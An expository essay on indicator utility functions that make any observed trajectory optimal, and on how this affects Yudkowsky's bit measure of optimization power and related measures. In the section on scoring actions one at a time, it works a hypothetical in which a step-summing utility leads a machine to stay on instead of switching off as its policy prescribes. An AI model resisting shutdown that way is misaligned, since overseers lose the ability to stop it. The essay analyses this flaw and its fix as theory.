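# Indicator utility functions that make any trajectory optimal

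## Outcomes, preferences and optimization measured in bits

An indicator utility function assigns 1 to every outcome in a chosen set and 0 to all others. If the set contains only the outcome that actually occurred, that outcome is the best possible one, whatever it was and however it came about. This is mathematically trivial, but it matters because several researchers have tried to express optimization (the steering of events toward a target, whether by a person, a machine or natural selection) as a quantity that an observer can calculate. The observer cannot calculate it until someone specifies the target.

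Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, raised the difficulty when he proposed one such quantity in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). If someone flips a coin thirty times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails, he asked, how does anyone know that no mind wanted exactly that string? Examining the string more closely will not help much, because a good password also looks like noise to everyone except its owner. How serious this difficulty is for Yudkowsky's measure depends on what goes into the measure, which requires some definitions to explain.

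### States, histories and policies

A cyclist passes three crossings. At each one she sees a red or green traffic light, then rides one block north or one block east. A *state* is how things stand at one moment. After two crossings, for example, she might be one block north and one block east of her start. A *history*, or *trajectory*, is everything that happens from start to finish, including her own actions. One possible history is "red light, east; green light, north; green light, north". Several histories can end in the same state, because a state leaves out the path that led to it. For example, riding north and then east brings her to the same corner as riding east and then north.

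An *outcome* is one of the alternatives being compared, such as the ride north, north, east. The *outcome space* is the set of all the alternatives, and someone has to choose it. The cyclist has 64 possible histories if we count lights as well as turns. An observer who cares only about the cyclist's route has eight outcomes, and one who cares only about the corner where she stops has four.

The theory of artificial agents routinely ranks whole histories, not just final outcomes. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines utility on sequences of states. It also places the utility function outside the agent, so the function defines the designer's problem and the agent need not represent it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) defines a history as an alternating list of actions and observations and gives every finite history a number between 0 and 1.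 *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) likewise assigns a utility to each possible interaction history, to widen the range of goals open to AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Definitions this general allow extremely fine-grained preferences. No axiom prevents two rides that differ in a single turn at a single crossing from having different utilities.

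A *policy* is a rule that specifies what a system does after each possible partial history. "North on green, east on red" is a policy for the cyclist. It is compatible with eight histories, one for each sequence of lights. A single ride doesn't show the whole policy, because the policy also specifies what she would have done at lights she never saw. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems that arise for agents who are part of the world they act on, describes AIXI with a policy of this kind, in which each action is a function of all earlier actions, observations and rewards.

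### Orderings and utilities

A *preference ordering* determines, for any two outcomes, which is at least as good as the other. If the cyclist wants to get as far north as she can, the corner three blocks north ranks first and the corner three blocks east last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists the two standard conditions. *Completeness* means every pair of outcomes is comparable, and *transitivity* means that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. These conditions allow ties but not loops, and Yudkowsky took the same view of loops in a slightly earlier essay, *Optimization* (2008). In evolutionary biology, one gene variant can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. He would not describe a system that cycles through such a loop as optimizing, unless the stages along the way had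 high value in themselves.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a utility function can represent a preference ordering over a finite set of options if and only if the ordering is complete and transitive. In its example, a traveler prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Assigning 1, 2 and 3 to Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represents her preferences, and so does assigning 0, 7 and 1,000, because only the order of the numbers matters in an *ordinal* utility function.

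Measuring how much better Cardiff is requires a *cardinal* utility function, which is usually built from gambles. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, a traveler who is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam gives Bangkok a utility of 3/4. Yudkowsky's measure doesn't use these distances to score a single outcome, only the order of preference. He uses a full utility function only to judge plans with uncertain results, by counting how many of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. A utility function that takes only the values 0 and 1 amounts to an ordering with two tiers, which is enough to score a single outcome.

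### Counting the outcomes that do at least as well

The measure also requires a *baseline*, the probability distribution over outcomes that an observer assumes would hold without optimization. For the cyclist, it might be a fair coin flip at each crossing, which gives every route a probability of 1/8.

Optimization can then be measured by how small a target the process hit. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* is a Toyota Corolla, made of roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms is a working vehicle, let alone one as good as a Corolla. Some arrangements would be faster, safer and more economical cars, so the Corolla is not optimal. It is still highly optimized, because its designers had to find a tiny region of the space of possible arrangements to produce it.

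To put a number on this, take the actual outcome and collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, the actual one included. Add up their baseline probabilities. The result is the chance of doing at least this well without any optimization, and minus its base-two logarithm is the *optimization power* in bits:

optimization power of *x* = −log₂ (sum of *P*(*y*) over every outcome *y* that ranks at least as high as *x*)

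Here *P* is the baseline. Each extra bit halves the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good. Twenty bits therefore correspond to a probability of about one in a million (1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576).

Suppose someone ranks the cyclist's eight routes from best to worst without ties, and the baseline makes them equally likely.

| Rank of the actual outcome | Outcomes at least as good | Baseline probability | Bits |
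|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2/8 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 4 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 6 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 8 (worst) | 8 | 8/8 | 0 |

The best route scores 3 bits, the second best 2 and the worst 0. Moving from second place to first adds a whole bit, but moving up one place from the bottom adds only about a fifth of a bit, because almost all routes do at least as well as the second worst.

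Ties lower the scores of the tied states. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* worked through an eight-state puzzle in which six states tie for last place. The top two states still score 3 and 2 bits, but each of the six scores 0 because all eight states are at least as good as it.

The score also has a maximum, which is minus the logarithm of the baseline probability of the top tier. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. It might vaporize the coin and then build enormous installations to make sure the coin is gone. It would still score no more than about one bit, because an ordinary flip would have avoided heads half the time. The formula does not include effort or resources used. Yudkowsky accepts this, and in *Optimization* he suggests measuring intelligence by dividing the score by the resources used.

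A cyclist who flips a coin at every crossing averages about 1.1 bits on the table above, so a score of one or two bits is very weak evidence of optimization. If the ordering was fixed before the ride, the baseline chance of scoring *k* bits or more is at most one in 2ᵏ, because the outcomes that score so well are all at the top of the ranking and their combined probability cannot exceed that figure. Yudkowsky therefore treats highly optimized events as strong evidence of an optimization process.

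One of his readers objected that the score has the same flaw that critics find in p-values. It uses the probability of doing this well *or better*, whereas a Bayesian would compare the probability of the exact result with and without an optimizer. If any optimizer that could be present would reach at least 100 bits, then a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right, but it affects only what one can infer from the score.

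### Where the ordering comes from

The calculation requires three inputs: an outcome space, an ordering and a baseline. Changing any one of them can change the score of the same event. With the coin-flip baseline, the ride north, north, north scores 3 bits if the goal is to get the cyclist as far north as possible. If the ordering changes so that the goal is to get her as far east as possible, the ride scores 0 bits, because every route does at least as well. If the goal stays north but the baseline changes so that a rider with no destination in mind would go north three times out of four (perhaps because the road slopes that way), the chance of three norths rises to 27/64 and the score falls to about 1.25 bits. With the fair coin and the northward goal, but a coarser outcome space containing only "mostly north" and "mostly east", the ride scores 1 bit.

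Yudkowsky takes these inputs as given. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he introduces his measure of optimization with the words "supposing you have" a preference ordering and a measure over the space of outcomes. The ordering comes from outside the formula but may be implicit, so a process with no written goals, such as natural selection, can still qualify.

This assumption is harmless in the cases that make the measure attractive. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) describes watching the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A weaker player cannot predict Kasparov's moves but can predict the result, because everyone knows what counts as success in chess. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city cannot guess the next turn but knows where the car will end up. In both cases, the observer knew the target before the event, from a source other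 than the event.

Nobody has supplied a target for the thirty coin flips. In a comment on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson raised the general worry that any behavior might count as optimizing some preferences unless one starts with a fairly narrow view of which preferences are possible. He added that this does not seem to cause much trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that talk of a target is justified only if it shortens the description of what happens. The measure itself does not include that condition. Its formula has no term for who chose the ordering, when, or on what grounds, and it works with any complete and transitive ordering, including one drawn up afterwards from the outcome itself.

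## How the construction works, and its variants

Suppose the cyclist has finished a ride: red light, east; green light, north; green light, north. An observer can now write down a utility function that gives this ride 1 and gives the other 63 possible histories 0. This function is the *history indicator*. If *h*₀ stands for the history that occurred, then

*U*(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*₀, and *U*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

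Two lines prove that *h*₀ is the only maximum:

1. The actual history has utility 1.
2. Every other history has utility 0, which is less than 1.

The proof applies equally to a stone rolling down a hill, and it does not depend on how many histories there are or how probable each one is.

The particular numbers don't matter either. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a page by a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the general point that any history of behavior is consistent with a utility function that rates that history above every other. The history indicator leaves the other 63 histories tied, but an observer who puts the cyclist's ride first could also rank them without ties in about 2 × 10⁸⁷ ways, and the ride itself gives no reason to prefer one of these rankings to another.

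An even simpler function gives every history the same utility, say 0. No ride then beats any other, so the actual ride is optimal, but so are the other 63. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function *trivial* if every policy under consideration gets the same reward from it. Yudkowsky's measure distinguishes this tie from a unique maximum because it counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one, which is one outcome under the history indicator and all of them under the constant function.

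### From one ride to a whole policy

The history indicator depends on the lights as well as the turns, so if the cyclist follows the same rule tomorrow but meets different lights, her ride scores 0. An observer who wants to credit the rule itself needs the *policy indicator*, which gives 1 to every history in which each action is the one the policy prescribes at that point, and 0 to the rest. For "north on green, east on red", the eight compatible histories score 1 and the other 56 score 0.

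A system that follows a policy π produces only histories that agree with π, so it always scores 1, whatever its environment does. No history scores more than 1, so no policy can do better. A policy with any chance of departing from π has some chance of scoring 0, which puts its expected utility below 1. The only other policies that tie with π differ from it only after partial histories that never occur, so in practice they behave as π does.

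Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proved this for artificial agents. A draft was available by April 2011, when Tyler (2011) linked to it in an online discussion group. Dewey compared agents that maximize a reward signal with observation-utility maximizers, or O-maximizers, which choose actions according to the expected utility of their whole history of actions and observations. He argued that reward maximizers share a characteristic pattern of behavior. He noted that a matching result for O-maximizers would be convenient but is impossible, because any agent can be written as an O-maximizer.

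His proof starts from an arbitrary agent *A*, described by a function that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. In his notation, *y* stands for actions and *x* for observations, and the action at step *k* is

*y*ₖ = *A*(*yx*₍<ₖ₎),

where *yx*₍<ₖ₎ is the history before step *k*. Dewey then defines a utility function that equals 1 if every action in the history is the one *A* would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. Consider an agent that maximizes this function. At the first step, doing what *A* would do keeps a utility of 1 within reach, and doing anything else fixes the utility at 0 for the rest of the run. The same is true at the second step, and at every step after that. The maximizer therefore acts as *A* does from start to finish.

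To evaluate its options, this maximizer has to work out what *A* would do. Readers of the draft disagreed about whether such a machine really maximizes anything, since it finds *A*'s action, assigns it the value 1 and then takes it. The proof holds either way, because it concerns only which actions the machine takes.

Other people wrote down the same function in online discussions before 2018. One of them named it the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

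Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, also reached this construction while asking whether an observer can infer what people want from what they do. They describe a person by two components: a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. For any policy π, they define a reward function that gives 1 to the action π takes in each state and 0 to every other action. They pair it with a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In every state that is the action π takes, so the resulting policy is π.

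The same policy results if both components change sign, so that the planner minimizes reward and π's actions earn −1. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a reward function that is 0 everywhere. It yields π only with an "indifferent" planner, which outputs π whatever the reward function. The constant function is compatible with every policy, so it cannot explain why the person follows this one, and the planner has to contain the whole description of her behavior. With the indicator, the reward function contains that description and the planner can be very simple.

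The set of histories that score 1 can include more than the histories from a single run or policy. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used a broader set in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed training AI systems on a learned model of what the user wants, and they needed to show that a suitable reward function exists. Let *H* be the set of histories in which the system behaves as intended and avoids a list of known problems, such as interfering with its own off switch. They argued that if *H* is not empty, a reward function that gives 1 if and only if the history is in *H* has optimal policies that behave well. This is an existence proof, so nobody needs to be able to list the members of *H*.

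### Scoring one action at a time

The version that AI Impacts cites comes from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who published it in 2018. His formula scores actions separately:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Here *h* is the partial history up to the moment of choice. A system earns a point each time it does what the policy prescribes. The policy earns a point at every step, so Shah concluded that it maximizes the total. He used the formula to argue that a system can count as an expected utility maximizer without pursuing goals in the ordinary sense. He pointed to Leike and colleagues for an earlier version of the construction.

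One of that paper's co-authors replied that the two versions are not equivalent. A system might depart from the policy now to collect more points later, for instance by avoiding an action that would end the run.

Suppose a machine can run for up to four steps, and its policy is to switch it off at step one. Because a policy specifies an action for every partial history, this one also specifies that the machine waits if it is still running after step one.

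| Behavior | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum of step scores | Score for the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off at once | 1 | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Stay on, then wait three times | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Switching off earns one point and ends the run. Staying on earns nothing at step one, but the machine can then collect three points by following the policy's instructions for a machine that stayed on. A machine that maximizes the sum will stay on, even though the formula was supposed to reproduce a policy that switches it off immediately.

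Requiring the whole history to match fixes the problem. Once the machine departs from the policy, it scores 0 for the rest of the run, even if it follows the policy afterwards. Dewey's function already had this feature, because it gives 1 only if every action matches.

Shah agreed, and said he had been assuming runs that never end, for which either version works. Both also work for runs of a fixed length. If every run lasts ten steps, the policy earns ten points and any departure leaves at most nine. In an endless run the plain sum would be infinite, so the points at each successive step are usually multiplied by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. The policy then earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is the largest possible total, and every departure loses at least one term. The flaw appears only if the system's choices affect the number of steps.

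### When chance is involved

The history indicator makes the actual history the best one, but an observer may also want to know which *policy* is best under it. Here chance matters, because the cyclist does not control the lights. As *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains, a policy induces a probability distribution over histories. For the actual ride, the probability is

*P*(*h*₀) = (probability of the lights she met) × (probability of the turns she took, given those lights).

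This probability is also the policy's expected utility under the history indicator, because the policy scores 1 with probability *P*(*h*₀) and 0 otherwise. The policy affects only the second factor, which is at most 1 and equals 1 only if the policy is certain to take the actual action at every step of the actual history.

If each light is red or green with equal probability, independently of the others, the first factor is 1/8, so no policy can do better than 1/8. "North on green, east on red" achieves this, and so does "east, then north twice, whatever the lights". A deterministic policy that responds to the lights has to cover 14 cases: two at the first crossing, four at the second and eight at the third. Matching the actual ride fixes the choice in three of these cases, and either choice works in the other eleven, so 2¹¹, or 2,048, different policies tie for best.

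These policies may disagree completely about what to do at lights the cyclist never met. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a policy with the highest possible expected value at the start takes optimal actions after every partial history it can reach. The tie is consistent with this because once one light differs from the actual ride, the score is certain to be 0 and every later turn is equally good.

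When a system randomizes, the history indicator makes the outcome optimal without making the policy optimal. If the cyclist flips a coin at each crossing and happens to ride east, north, north after those lights, her ride is still the unique best history. But her policy had only a 1/64 chance of producing it, 1/8 for the lights times 1/8 for the coin flips. A policy committed to those turns would have been eight times as likely to produce the ride, so hers is not the best policy.

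The policy indicator also needs adjusting when a policy specifies only the probabilities of actions, because there is then no single action for a history to match. A natural fix is to give utility 1 to every history the policy might produce. Suppose the cyclist rides north on green and flips a coin on red. Three of the four combinations of light and turn are possible at each crossing, so 3³, or 27, of the 64 histories get utility 1. Her policy always produces one of these 27 histories, so it is optimal. The policies "north on green, east on red" and "always north" do too, so they are also optimal. If she flips a coin at every crossing, every history is possible and the indicator is constant.

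| Histories with utility 1 | How many of the 64 | Best expected utility | Which policies achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual ride | 1 | 1/8 | Any policy certain to match its turns along its path |
| Rides that fit "north on green, east on red" | 8 | 1 | That policy only |
| Rides that go north on every green light | 27 | 1 | Any policy that always goes north on green |
| All rides | 64 | 1 | Every policy |

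Some utility functions on these histories make a randomizing policy optimal, but none makes it the only optimal policy. The expected utility of choosing between two actions at random is a weighted average of their separate expected utilities, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves a general result of this kind, stated in terms of preferences. Under its assumptions, a policy is optimal if and only if, after each attainable partial history, it gives positive probability only to optimal actions. A randomizing policy can therefore be optimal only if all the actions it mixes are optimal, and then always taking one of them is optimal too.

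Readers of Dewey's draft argued over whether this case ever arises. One gave the example of a machine that picks between options with equal probability. Another replied that a real machine's random number generator is itself a computation, so the machine is deterministic and Dewey's proof applies. That reply works for pseudorandom numbers, which a program calculates from a starting value, but not for a machine that draws on a truly random physical process. An observer could handle such a machine by counting each result of the process as an observation. The coin-flipping cyclist then has a deterministic policy, "ride the way the coin falls", and the ordinary policy indicator singles it out. This enlarges the outcome space from 64 histories to 512.

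A critic raised a different objection about chance, that the indicator cannot be extended to lotteries in the usual way. Utility theory ranks lotteries as well as outcomes, but the critic argued that a lottery somebody actually holds is already part of a history, which the indicator has marked 1 or 0. The critic seems to confuse the situation before the draw with the situation after it. The lottery's expected utility before the draw is the probability that it leads to a history marked 1, and the utility becomes 1 or 0 only once the draw has settled which history occurs. Any utility function likewise gives a lottery ticket an expected value before the draw and an actual value afterwards.

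Randomness in the environment also adds a condition to Leike and colleagues' existence proof. An agent that receives 1 only for histories in *H* will choose the policy most likely to stay in *H*. It is certain to stay there only if some policy does so however the environment behaves, which is a stronger requirement than *H* containing some history.

### Markov decision processes

The constructions of Dewey, Leike and Shah all use a utility that can depend on the past, but much of reinforcement learning uses rewards that cannot. A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a transition rule, a reward function and the discount factor γ. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action, and the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next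 state. A *stationary* policy chooses each action, possibly at random, based only on the current state.

The cyclist fits this description if a state consists of the corner she has reached and the color of the light in front of her. The reward for a turn at the second crossing can then depend on where she is, but not on the color of the first light.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in any such process without a specified reward function, every stationary policy is optimal under some reward function. Their proof assigns a reward of 0 to any action the policy has a nonzero probability of taking in the current state, and −1 to any other action. The policy's total reward is therefore always 0, which is the highest possible total because no reward is positive.

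For a deterministic policy, this is Armstrong and Mindermann's reward function with 1 subtracted from every value. Subtracting a constant can change which behavior is optimal if the system can cut a run short. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that adding one to a reward function makes no such difference, which is true if all runs are equally long or endless. In the four-step machine, with scores of 0 and −1, switching off at once gives a total of 0, and staying on gives −1 + 0 + 0 + 0, or −1, so the machine now does best by following the policy and switching off. Using 0 and −1 fixes the flaw in the step-by-step sum without any need to remember earlier actions, because a longer run can't earn extra points.

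Under Skalse and colleagues' reward function, a deterministic policy is uniquely optimal only in the states that it visits, so their claim that it is the only optimal policy is slightly too strong. Elsewhere in the same paper, they observe that changing what a policy does in a state it never reaches has no effect on how often it visits any state or takes any action. For example, a cyclist who always rides north never reaches the corner one block east of her start, so a policy that differs from hers only at that corner earns the same reward.

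The proposition covers policies that depend only on the current state. It can also cover a cyclist who remembers earlier lights if the state encodes the whole history, a standard technique that Armstrong and Mindermann mention. Each partial history is then a separate state, so the proposition applies to every policy that the policy indicator covers.

Making a chosen policy optimal is much easier than controlling how all the others rank. Skalse and colleagues examine a process with two states and two actions, in which the action determines the next state. Its four deterministic policies can be ranked from best to worst in 24 ways, but reward functions can produce only 12 of these rankings.

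*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also shows that some sets of policies are not the complete set of optimal policies for any reward function. In the two-state process, for example, no reward function makes "always take the first action" and "always take the second action" the only optimal policies. If both are optimal from either starting state, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two policies that take different actions in different states are optimal too. By contrast, a utility function can rank whole histories in any order, so an observer can choose any ranking of the cyclist's 64 rides.

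## What the bit measures report

Yudkowsky's measure sets an upper limit on the score for each outcome, even if an observer can choose any ranking of histories. That limit depends only on how likely the outcome was under the baseline.

### The surprisal ceiling

The *surprisal* of an outcome is minus the base-two logarithm of its baseline probability, so calculating it doesn't require a preference ordering. An outcome with a baseline probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

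Let *x* be the outcome that occurred, *P* the baseline, and take any ordering at all. Then:

1. Every outcome is at least as good as itself, so *x* is one of the outcomes that rank at least as high as *x*.
2. The baseline probability of all those outcomes together is therefore at least *P*(*x*).
3. Minus the logarithm gets smaller as a probability gets larger, so the optimization power of *x* is at most −log₂ *P*(*x*), its surprisal.

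The score reaches this ceiling only if every other outcome ranked at least as high as *x* has a baseline probability of zero. If every outcome has a nonzero baseline probability, *x* must rank above all the others. The history indicator ranks *x* this way, but any other ranking with *x* alone in first place gives the same score, because the order of the outcomes below *x* doesn't affect it.

Calling an outcome "maximally optimized" in this sense means that it ranks first and that its score equals its improbability. It ranks first because the observer wrote the ranking that way, and its improbability can be calculated without specifying a goal.

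An example with two dice shows how little this measure has to do with steering. A total of seven has a probability of 1/6 and a total of two has a probability of 1/36, so their surprisals are 2.58 and 5.17 bits. If an observer scores each total by its own indicator function, a total of two counts as exactly twice as optimized as a total of seven, even though the person throwing the dice did nothing different.

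Choosing the ranking after seeing the outcome also removes the guarantee that chance alone will rarely produce a high score. That guarantee depends on fixing one ranking in advance, so that only a few outcomes can be near the top. If the ranking changes with the outcome, any outcome can be at the top.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky describes his score as the surprise an observer would feel at an event, assuming no optimizer was present. The event he means is "something at least this good happened", which the history indicator narrows to "exactly this happened".

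This partly answers the reader who compared the score to a p-value, because under the indicator no event is better than the observed one. But he also wanted to divide by the event's probability with an optimizer present, which the score does not include. If a supposed optimizer would have produced a particular string of thirty flips with probability 1 in 2³⁰, the same as a fair coin, then the ratio is one and the string is no evidence of an optimizer, whatever its score.

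### Thirty coin flips

Thirty flips of a fair coin can produce 2³⁰ equally likely sequences, so each sequence has a surprisal of 30 bits and scores 30 bits under its own indicator. If someone had instead said beforehand that more heads is better, sequences with equal numbers of heads would tie.

| Heads in the string | Strings at least as good | Bits if more heads is better | Bits under the string's own indicator |
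|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 25 | 174,437 | 12.6 | 30 |
| 20 | 53,009,102 | 4.34 | 30 |
| 15 | 614,429,672 | 0.81 | 30 |
| 10 | 1,050,777,737 | 0.03 | 30 |
| 0 | 1,073,741,824 | 0 | 30 |

A string with 15 heads scores about 0.8 bits because a fair coin gives at least 15 heads about 57 percent of the time. This figure is above one half because all strings with exactly 15 heads count as equally good. The same string scores 30 bits under its own indicator. The difference of about 29 bits comes entirely from the change of ordering, since the coin, the baseline and the string are the same in both calculations.

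In the top row, thirty heads in a row and a jumble of heads and tails both get the maximum score, the first under a goal stated in advance and the second under a goal written to fit it. The score doesn't show which kind of goal was used.

### Measures that use the size of utilities

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of outcomes, which several people have thought a defect. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) points out that a solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Alex Altair, a researcher on optimization, raised a related doubt in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). Two optimizers could reach the same utility, with the same share of possibilities better than what each achieved. They would get the same score even if some of the possibilities the second one missed were enormously better than any the first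 one missed.

A measure that accounts for such differences might treat the history indicator more sensibly. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel reviewed the proposed measures in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) and added others in a follow-up three months later. Most of these measures compare a default distribution over outcomes, which serves as the baseline, with the distribution that results from an action.

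To test the bit measures, suppose that *N* outcomes are equally likely by default, and assign utility 1 to the one that occurred and 0 to the rest. Suppose also that the resulting distribution assigns probability 1 to the actual outcome. This assumption favors the claim of optimization, because a fair coin flipped thirty more times would probably give a different string.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel first tried to adapt Yudkowsky's formula by weighting each outcome's probability by its utility, measured from the utility of the worst outcome. They take the fraction of expected utility under the default distribution that comes from outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one. The score is minus the logarithm of that fraction.

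On a graded goal, this works much like the original. If utility is the number of heads in thirty flips, a string with 15 heads scores 0.63 bits and a string of 30 heads scores 29. Under the history indicator, only the actual outcome has any utility, so it supplies all of the default expected utility. The fraction is therefore 1, and the score is 0 bits.

The measure gives a score of 0 for achieving any all-or-nothing goal, contrived or not. If someone names a thirty-flip string in advance and then produces it, all of the expected utility again comes from successes, so the score is 0. A chess player who cares only about winning also scores 0 when she wins. A score of 0 therefore can't show that the indicator is contrived.

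The zero is also fragile. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel noticed that someone can change the score by adding an imaginary outcome that is terrible and has no chance of occurring. They concluded that this could make the score arbitrarily low, but the algebra goes the other way. If the imaginary disaster has utility −*M*, the fraction under the indicator becomes

(1 + *M*) / (1 + *NM*).

With eight outcomes and *M* = 1, the fraction is 2/9, and the score rises from 0 to 2.17 bits. As *M* grows, the fraction approaches 1/8 and the score approaches 3 bits, which is Yudkowsky's figure. The same happens under any utility function, because a sufficiently bad worst case makes the differences among the other outcomes negligible, so only their probabilities matter. They are right to worry about the measure's sensitivity, but they have the direction wrong.

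**Altair's ratio.** Altair wanted a measure with the same sign as the change in expected utility. He also wanted constant optimization to produce exponential growth, since things that improve themselves get better at improving. This led him to divide the rate of change of expected utility by its absolute value, although he found the absolute value ad hoc. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel adapted the ratio to a single action:

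(expected utility after the action − default expected utility) / |default expected utility|.

Under the indicator, expected utility rises from 1/*N* to 1, so the ratio of the increase to the starting value is (1 − 1/*N*) / (1/*N*), or *N* − 1. For thirty flips it is 1,073,741,823. This ratio is surprisal on a different scale, since adding one and taking the base-two logarithm gives the surprisal, 30 bits.

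The ratio depends on where the zero of utility lies, which is usually a matter of convention. If success counts as 0 and failure as −1, the indicator ranks everything as before, but the ratio becomes exactly 1 for every *N*. Altair noticed this and suggested that utility might have a natural zero at the point where an optimizer has no resources and can't do anything. That might make sense for an animal or a machine, but it is hard to see what it would mean for a function whose two values were chosen to label one string of coin flips.

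A commenter on Altair's essay proposed another repair, dividing by the standard deviation of the available options' expected utilities, so that shifting or stretching the utilities no longer changes the score. If there are *N* options and each leads to a different outcome, the standard deviation under the indicator is √(*N* − 1)/*N*, and the score is √(*N* − 1). The thirty-flip string then lies about 32,768 standard deviations above the average, as would any other string under its own indicator.

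In their follow-up, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel asked whether a better measure was possible. They wanted it to meet six reasonable conditions. It should vary continuously with its inputs, and it should not change when utility is rescaled or shifted. It should be zero when expected utility stays the same and rise whenever expected utility rises. The score of a random mixture of two results should be the corresponding average of their scores.

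Any measure that meets all six conditions is provably expected utility, with its zero at the default level and some choice of unit. If the unit is the gap between success and failure, the indicator scores 1 − 1/*N* for *N* outcomes, or 7/8 for eight. If the unit is the standard deviation under the default distribution, it scores √(*N* − 1) again. The choice of unit can make the same history look barely better than chance or astronomically better.

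Yudkowsky's measure avoids this result by breaking some of the conditions. For example, if three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, getting the middle one for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An even gamble between the worst and the best has a lower expected utility of 2 but a higher average score of 0.79 bits, because the best outcome scores so many bits.

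**Description length.** John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, connected utility to bits by another route. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* presents it, his method turns a utility function *u* into a probability distribution in which better outcomes are more probable:

*q*(*x*) = 2^*u*(*x*) / (sum of 2^*u*(*y*) over every outcome *y*).

An efficient code for this distribution describes *x* in −log₂ *q*(*x*) bits, so each extra point of utility shortens the description by one bit. Maximizing expected utility is therefore equivalent to minimizing the average description length.

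Under the indicator, the sum in the denominator is 2 + (*N* − 1), or *N* + 1. The actual outcome takes log₂(*N* + 1) − 1 bits to describe and every other outcome takes log₂(*N* + 1) bits, so the difference is one bit for any *N*. With eight outcomes, the lengths are about 2.17 and 3.17 bits.

That single bit has no significance of its own, because it comes from setting the utility of success at 1. If the utility were 30 or 1,000, the difference would be 30 or 1,000 bits, though the preferences would be the same. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel made this objection to using Wentworth's result as a measure of optimization power, although the equivalence he proved is sound. Because the difference between the two descriptions depends on the choice of scale, it is not a surprisal, even when someone picks the scale that makes the numbers match.

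**Least disturbance.** The follow-up includes a proposal by Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents. The proposal starts with some measure of how much an action disturbs the default distribution, regardless of goals. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility. An action that changes a lot for a small gain counts as little optimization, because a much smaller change would have achieved the same gain.

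To measure disturbance, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = sum of *p*(*x*) log₂(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) over every outcome *x*.

The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes drawn from *p* with a code designed for *q*. It isn't symmetric. Here the default distribution comes first and the disturbed one second.

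Under the indicator, the only distribution with an expected utility of 1 is the one that makes the actual outcome certain. The other *N* − 1 outcomes have positive probability by default but zero probability after the disturbance. A code designed for the certain outcome has no finite descriptions for them, so the divergence is infinite.

Scores on this measure can also exceed the surprisal ceiling that limits Yudkowsky's measure, even when the chosen outcome is not certain. With eight equally likely outcomes, that ceiling is 3 bits, but raising the probability of the chosen outcome from 1/8 to 99 percent scores 5.3 bits, and raising it to 99.9 percent scores 8.2.

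The score can be infinite even when the target is neither contrived nor hard to hit. Suppose someone wants at least one head in thirty flips and rigs the coin to guarantee it. A fair coin would fail to do this less than once in a billion sets of thirty flips. The rigged coin still scores infinity, because it rules out thirty tails in a row, which had some chance of occurring by default.

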